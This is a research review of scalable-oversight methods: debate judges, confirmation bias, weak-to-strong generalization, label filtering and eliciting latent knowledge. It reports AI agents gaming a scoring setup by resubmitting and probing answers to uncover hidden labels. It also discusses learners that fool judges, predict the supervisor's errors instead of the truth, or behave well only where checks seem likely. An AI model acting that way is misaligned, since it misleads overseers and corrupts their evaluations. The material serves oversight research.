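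Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This especially helps training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the learner for a mistake. Judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they read the later rebuttals, so one independent criticism was enough.

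The study measures the quality of the verdicts but doesn't train a model on them. A model trained on them might discover arguments that fool both the critic and the judge. The researchers suggest that before using debate, developers should check whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Checking the critic's performance requires problems with known answers. For a question that nobody can answer, developers would have to assume that a critic that did well on solvable problems is also right about this one.

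### Judges who already trust the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that people judging an AI system they know is usually right will tend to accept its mistakes. Earlier debate experiments could hide this problem. If a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%, which is easy to beat. If the model chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%.

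In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions about medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each person discussed the questions with a model whose answers were right 75% of the time. Afterwards, the participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but did help on questions the model had got wrong.

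The second study gave people more time and better tools. The 106 participants each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they read GPT-4's answer, again correct 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, as accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people trust its conclusion.

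The pattern fits confirmation bias, but some of the questions that misled GPT-4 may also have misleading evidence online, which would make even an unbiased researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, too few to separate the two explanations. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. But two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others did very badly.

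Later results partly answer the objection. The 2026 debate experiments used open consultancy as their baseline and still found gains, though only with AI judges, which may not defer to a model the way people do. Carro and colleagues found that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models don't. The first study's result on wrong answers also suggests that making the judge consider both sides helps.

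Developers could also hide which answer the model prefers until the judge has decided. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible, because judges can often guess the model's preference. For example, a judge deciding whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what the model will say, and may have seen it be right about almost everything else.

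## Can a learner become better than a supervisor who knows less?

When a supervisor can't get the missing information, the learner has to train on some wrong labels. The learner can still become better than the supervisor, but this depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

Suppose a reviewer labels programs as safe or unsafe, and 70% of the labels are right. In one case, the reviewer is tired and makes mistakes at random. Most labels in a large group of similar programs will then almost always be correct. The majority label is wrong for about 8% of groups of 11 programs, but for only about 0.001% of groups of 101. A learner with enough data can therefore work out which programs are safe, even though no single label is reliable.

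In the other version, the reviewer never opens the libraries that programs import. A library flaw makes 30% of the programs unsafe, and the reviewer marks all of these as safe but labels the rest correctly. A learner that fits these labels learns to ignore library flaws, and more data only makes it more confident in its wrong predictions.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared these two kinds of error on science questions. Their students were simple classifiers that used all the features a language model had computed for each question, while the supervisor used only some of them. A supervisor with 30 features was right about 70% of the time, and students trained on its labels did hardly any better. Students trained on the true answers with 30% flipped at random became much more accurate than their labels.

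The researchers also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that was right 80% of the time. Students trained on these labels still reached about 80% accuracy, so they had filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues were mainly interested in a capability gap. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and the researchers studied this by using small models in place of the people. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a strong model outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels it trained on. The test has three steps:

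1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

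The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The supervisor and the student read the same inputs.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
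| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1 | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It works by letting the student keep a high-confidence answer that differs from the label.

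Burns and colleagues explain these gains by what the student already knows. A model trained on a great deal of text can already tell a happy review from an angry one, so the labels only have to show which distinction the developers want. But the student still copied some mistakes. It agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, and it began to overfit to the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Results were worst on chatbot preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

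### Getting close to the ceiling

More recent methods nearly reach the ceiling on some tasks. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, discard labels that are probably wrong. A small network reads the supervisor model's internal activations at the end of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, 98% of the labels that survived this filter were correct. These are average scores on five such tests, where supervisor and student again differ in capability and not in what they can read:

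| | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters supervising 14 billion | OLMo2, 1 billion supervising 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6 | 43.1 |
| Student before training | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Student trained on unfiltered labels | 86.0 | 74.7 |
| Student trained on filtered labels | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 87.0 | 81.2 |

The second row shows why a high PGR can be misleading. Before seeing any labels, both students were already far better than their supervisors and would have had a PGR of about 0.8. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student instead. By this measure, OLMo2 recovered 96% of the possible gain with filtered labels and 12% with unfiltered ones. Qwen3 recovered 87% even with unfiltered labels.

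The filter has to learn from correct labels on a related dataset. It carried over from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but did worse when the format of the task changed. In the program example, it could learn to discount the reviewer's judgments about library flaws only if someone else had found and recorded some of those flaws.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods (covered in the newsletter Import AI, April 2026). The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

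That figure probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also changed single answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The best method carried over to maths and coding datasets that the agents hadn't worked on. But another of their methods, which had reached 0.78, improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which is within the noise.

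### Which errors does the learner inherit?

Theories of weak-to-strong generalization must explain why the student doesn't just copy its supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories assume that the student has more capacity, has stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels, or stops training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors.

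One line of work relates the gain to the *misfit*, which measures how far the trained student's predictions differ from its supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes it as

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{supervisor}} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit, so the bound promises it no improvement. Disagreement isn't enough by itself, though, because these results often assume that the true rule is one the student could learn.

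Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of student, one that finds the closest match to its labels among the rules it can represent. Its squared error is

$$A + \|Pe\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the error it would have with correct labels, $e$ is the supervisor's error and $Pe$ is the part of that error the student can represent. Suppose $A$ is 2 and the supervisor's error of 5 consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. If the student can represent only the small part, its error is 3, which is better than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the large part, its error is 6. Li and Cai construct a pair of cases with these same totals to show that equally accurate supervisors can differ in value.

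Developers can't tell which case they are in from unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai describe two possible truths that are compatible with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. Under one, the student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and under the other it is 1 higher. They prove that a limited number of correct labels can show which case holds, although their results cover only learners whose predictions depend linearly on the labels.

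A mismatch between the supervisor's training data and the student's can also produce systematic errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. In the paper's model, both the supervisor and the student could learn the task perfectly from enough correctly labeled data, but the student needs less data and is less easily confused by the background. If unusual backgrounds are equally common in both datasets, enough weak labels always make the student better than the supervisor. If they are more common in one dataset, say 5% of the supervisor's data and 40% of the student's, the student may fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

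### Learning how far to trust each label

Trust functions have a predecessor that connects weak labels directly to privileged information. In Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, a cheap heuristic labels a large dataset and experts label a small part of it. Training has three stages:

1. The student trains on the heuristic's labels and learns a way to represent the data.
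2. A teacher learns from the experts' labels, using the student's representation. It then relabels all the data and gives an uncertainty $\Sigma(x)$ for each example.
3. The student trains on the new labels, with the size of each update multiplied by $e^{-\beta\Sigma(x)}$.

With $\beta = 1$, a label with no uncertainty has its full effect, and one with an uncertainty of 2 has 14% of that effect. The teacher's confidence is privileged information because the student uses it only in training. Like slack in SVM+, it shows which examples the student should give less weight.

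Dehghani and colleagues tested this on search over a collection of news articles, with a standard word-matching formula as the heuristic. Scores are mean average precision, which is higher when relevant articles rank nearer the top.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Heuristic | 0.250 |
| Student trained on expert labels only | 0.179 |
| Student trained on the heuristic's labels only | 0.270 |
| The same, then trained on expert labels | 0.281 |
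| Three stages without the uncertainty weighting | 0.298 |
| Full method | 0.312 |

The student outperformed the heuristic after training only on the heuristic's labels, years before anyone called this weak-to-strong generalization. Both had access to the same text, so they differed in capability. Adding expert labels improved the student further, and how the student used those labels mattered as much as having them.

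### Facts about the annotator

The extra information can also describe the person who supplied the label. *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) introduced TRAM, which gives a network two outputs that share most of their layers. Only the first output receives facts about the annotator. Training adjusts the first output and the shared layers together, then fits the second output with the shared layers fixed. Developers deploy only the second output. If one annotator labels carelessly, the first output can use the facts about that person to account for the strange labels, so the shared layers don't have to learn them.

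Provodin and colleagues dispute this explanation. They reran a simulation from the original paper in which the true curve is $\sin(2\pi x)$, but 30% of the labels come from an annotator who gives random values between −1 and 1. TRAM fitted the data better at first, but an ordinary network caught up with longer training. Both ended at roughly the average label,

$$0.7\sin(2\pi x) + 0.3 \times 0,$$

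which is 30% flatter than the truth. TRAM also did equally well when the researchers replaced the facts about the annotator with zeros, so its early lead came from the network's design.

This criticism of the simulation is convincing because TRAM aims to average over annotators, and an average that includes careless ones is still biased. Developers could recover the true curve by using the privileged output to predict what a reliable annotator would have said, but they would have to know which annotators were reliable.

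TRAM also failed to help on the four real datasets that Provodin and colleagues used. Those tests are less relevant to label noise, though, because the privileged information was data such as clicks and medical features, not facts about annotators. TRAM's developers do not appear to have published a reply. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) studies TRAM on mislabelled images with several kinds of privileged information, but it came out before the critique.

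### Specialists who can only rule things out

Another approach is to ask supervisors only for what they can judge reliably. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often tell that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements. Every specialist sees the whole case but lacks expertise outside their field, so this is a capability gap.

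For each question with $K$ possible answers, the developers pick one answer at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. A "no" rules that answer out. If the AI's answer is right, it always differs from the one ruled out. If it is wrong, it differs with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. Let $A$ be the AI's accuracy and $q$ the share of its answers that differ from the one ruled out. Then

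$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

This estimate is correct on average but noisier than one from ordinary labels. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ ruling-out labels, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the model's accuracy. That is about 4 labels with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, the model's accuracy was 78.0% according to the complete answer key. In three runs, 300 ruling-out labels gave an average estimate of 77.0% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for 300 ordinary labels. A weighted combination of the two kinds worked best, giving 78.0% with a standard deviation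 of 1.6 points.

The estimate can also guide training. Yin and colleagues used it to score candidates in an automated search for ways to combine several model calls into one system. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, maths and medical tests. Some of that gain may come from the automated search rather than from the estimate.

The method works because specialists are chosen at random, which turns each specialist's ignorance into noise with a known pattern that the formula can remove. But Yin and colleagues generated the labels from known answers, so their specialists never made mistakes. A real cardiologist who always failed to recognize a rare heart condition would rule out the correct answer, and the AI would lose credit for getting it right.

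### Weak critics

A supervisor who can't judge an answer may still make a useful comment about it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, an ICML workshop paper, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a weak model criticize a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. Both models see the same problem, so this is another capability gap. On 60 problems from the AIME maths contests, a critic that could solve only 40% of them raised the strong model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% with another pair of models.

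The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the criticism, because the baseline model had no chance to revise. In the earlier experiment by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak on prompts with strict requirements, revising without advice helped, while advice from an uninformed judge was harmful.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic, using on-policy self-distillation with the criticism in the teacher's prompt.

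| Test | Before training | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| 121 science questions | 38.2 | 42.7 | 39.3 |

The gain on instructions lasted, but most of the gain on science questions had disappeared by the end. The method also needs more than a weak supervisor, because it trains only on criticisms that led to a correct revised answer, and someone has to know which answers are correct. The critic's job is easier than judging, but filtering the criticisms still requires that harder judgment.

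### Telling the truth or predicting the supervisor

Even perfect training labels may not produce an honest learner. Suppose the developers in the program example remove every program with a library flaw, so all the remaining labels are correct. One learner might report whether a program is safe, and another might report whether the reviewer would call it safe. Both fit the training data perfectly, and they differ only on library flaws, where the developers have no labels. If the developers keep the programs with library flaws, the learner that predicts the reviewer matches 100% of the labels, while the honest one matches only 70%.

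In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, meaning getting a model to report what it knows even when the supervisor can't check. They use the term "human simulator" for a learner that reports what people would believe. Burns and colleagues describe the aim as a method that works even under worst-case assumptions, so good average results aren't enough to show that a method succeeds.

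One reply is that the truth may be easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. A capable model already needs an accurate picture of the world, and predicting a particular supervisor's mistakes takes extra work. Burns and colleagues found some support for this, since their larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did. But they also made the supervisor easy to predict by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated its answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence reward. They warn that current results may be too optimistic, because future models may be very good at predicting people after learning from so much human writing.

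Other researchers look for the truth inside the model. One of the methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* searches the student's activations for a signal that behaves as a true answer should. For example, if the model prefers the first of two chatbot answers, it should prefer the second when they swap places. The method gives more weight to training labels that agree with this signal. Combined with several other techniques, it reached a PGR of 0.93 on the test with unlimited submissions. Checking for consistency can rule out careless answers, but it can't separate the truth from a consistent mistake, because an accurate prediction of the supervisor's preference would also reverse when the answers swapped places.

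Developers could instead collect correct labels for some cases that the supervisor gets wrong, perhaps by paying for a thorough audit of a few libraries. A learner that predicts the reviewer's judgments would get these cases wrong. Li and Cai's theorems, trust functions and fidelity-weighted learning all suggest that a modest number of correct labels can be very valuable. But a learner could also fit the audited cases by telling the truth wherever an audit seems possible and predicting the reviewer everywhere else. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which strong models behaved as intended on prompts that their weak supervisor understood, but not on those it didn't.
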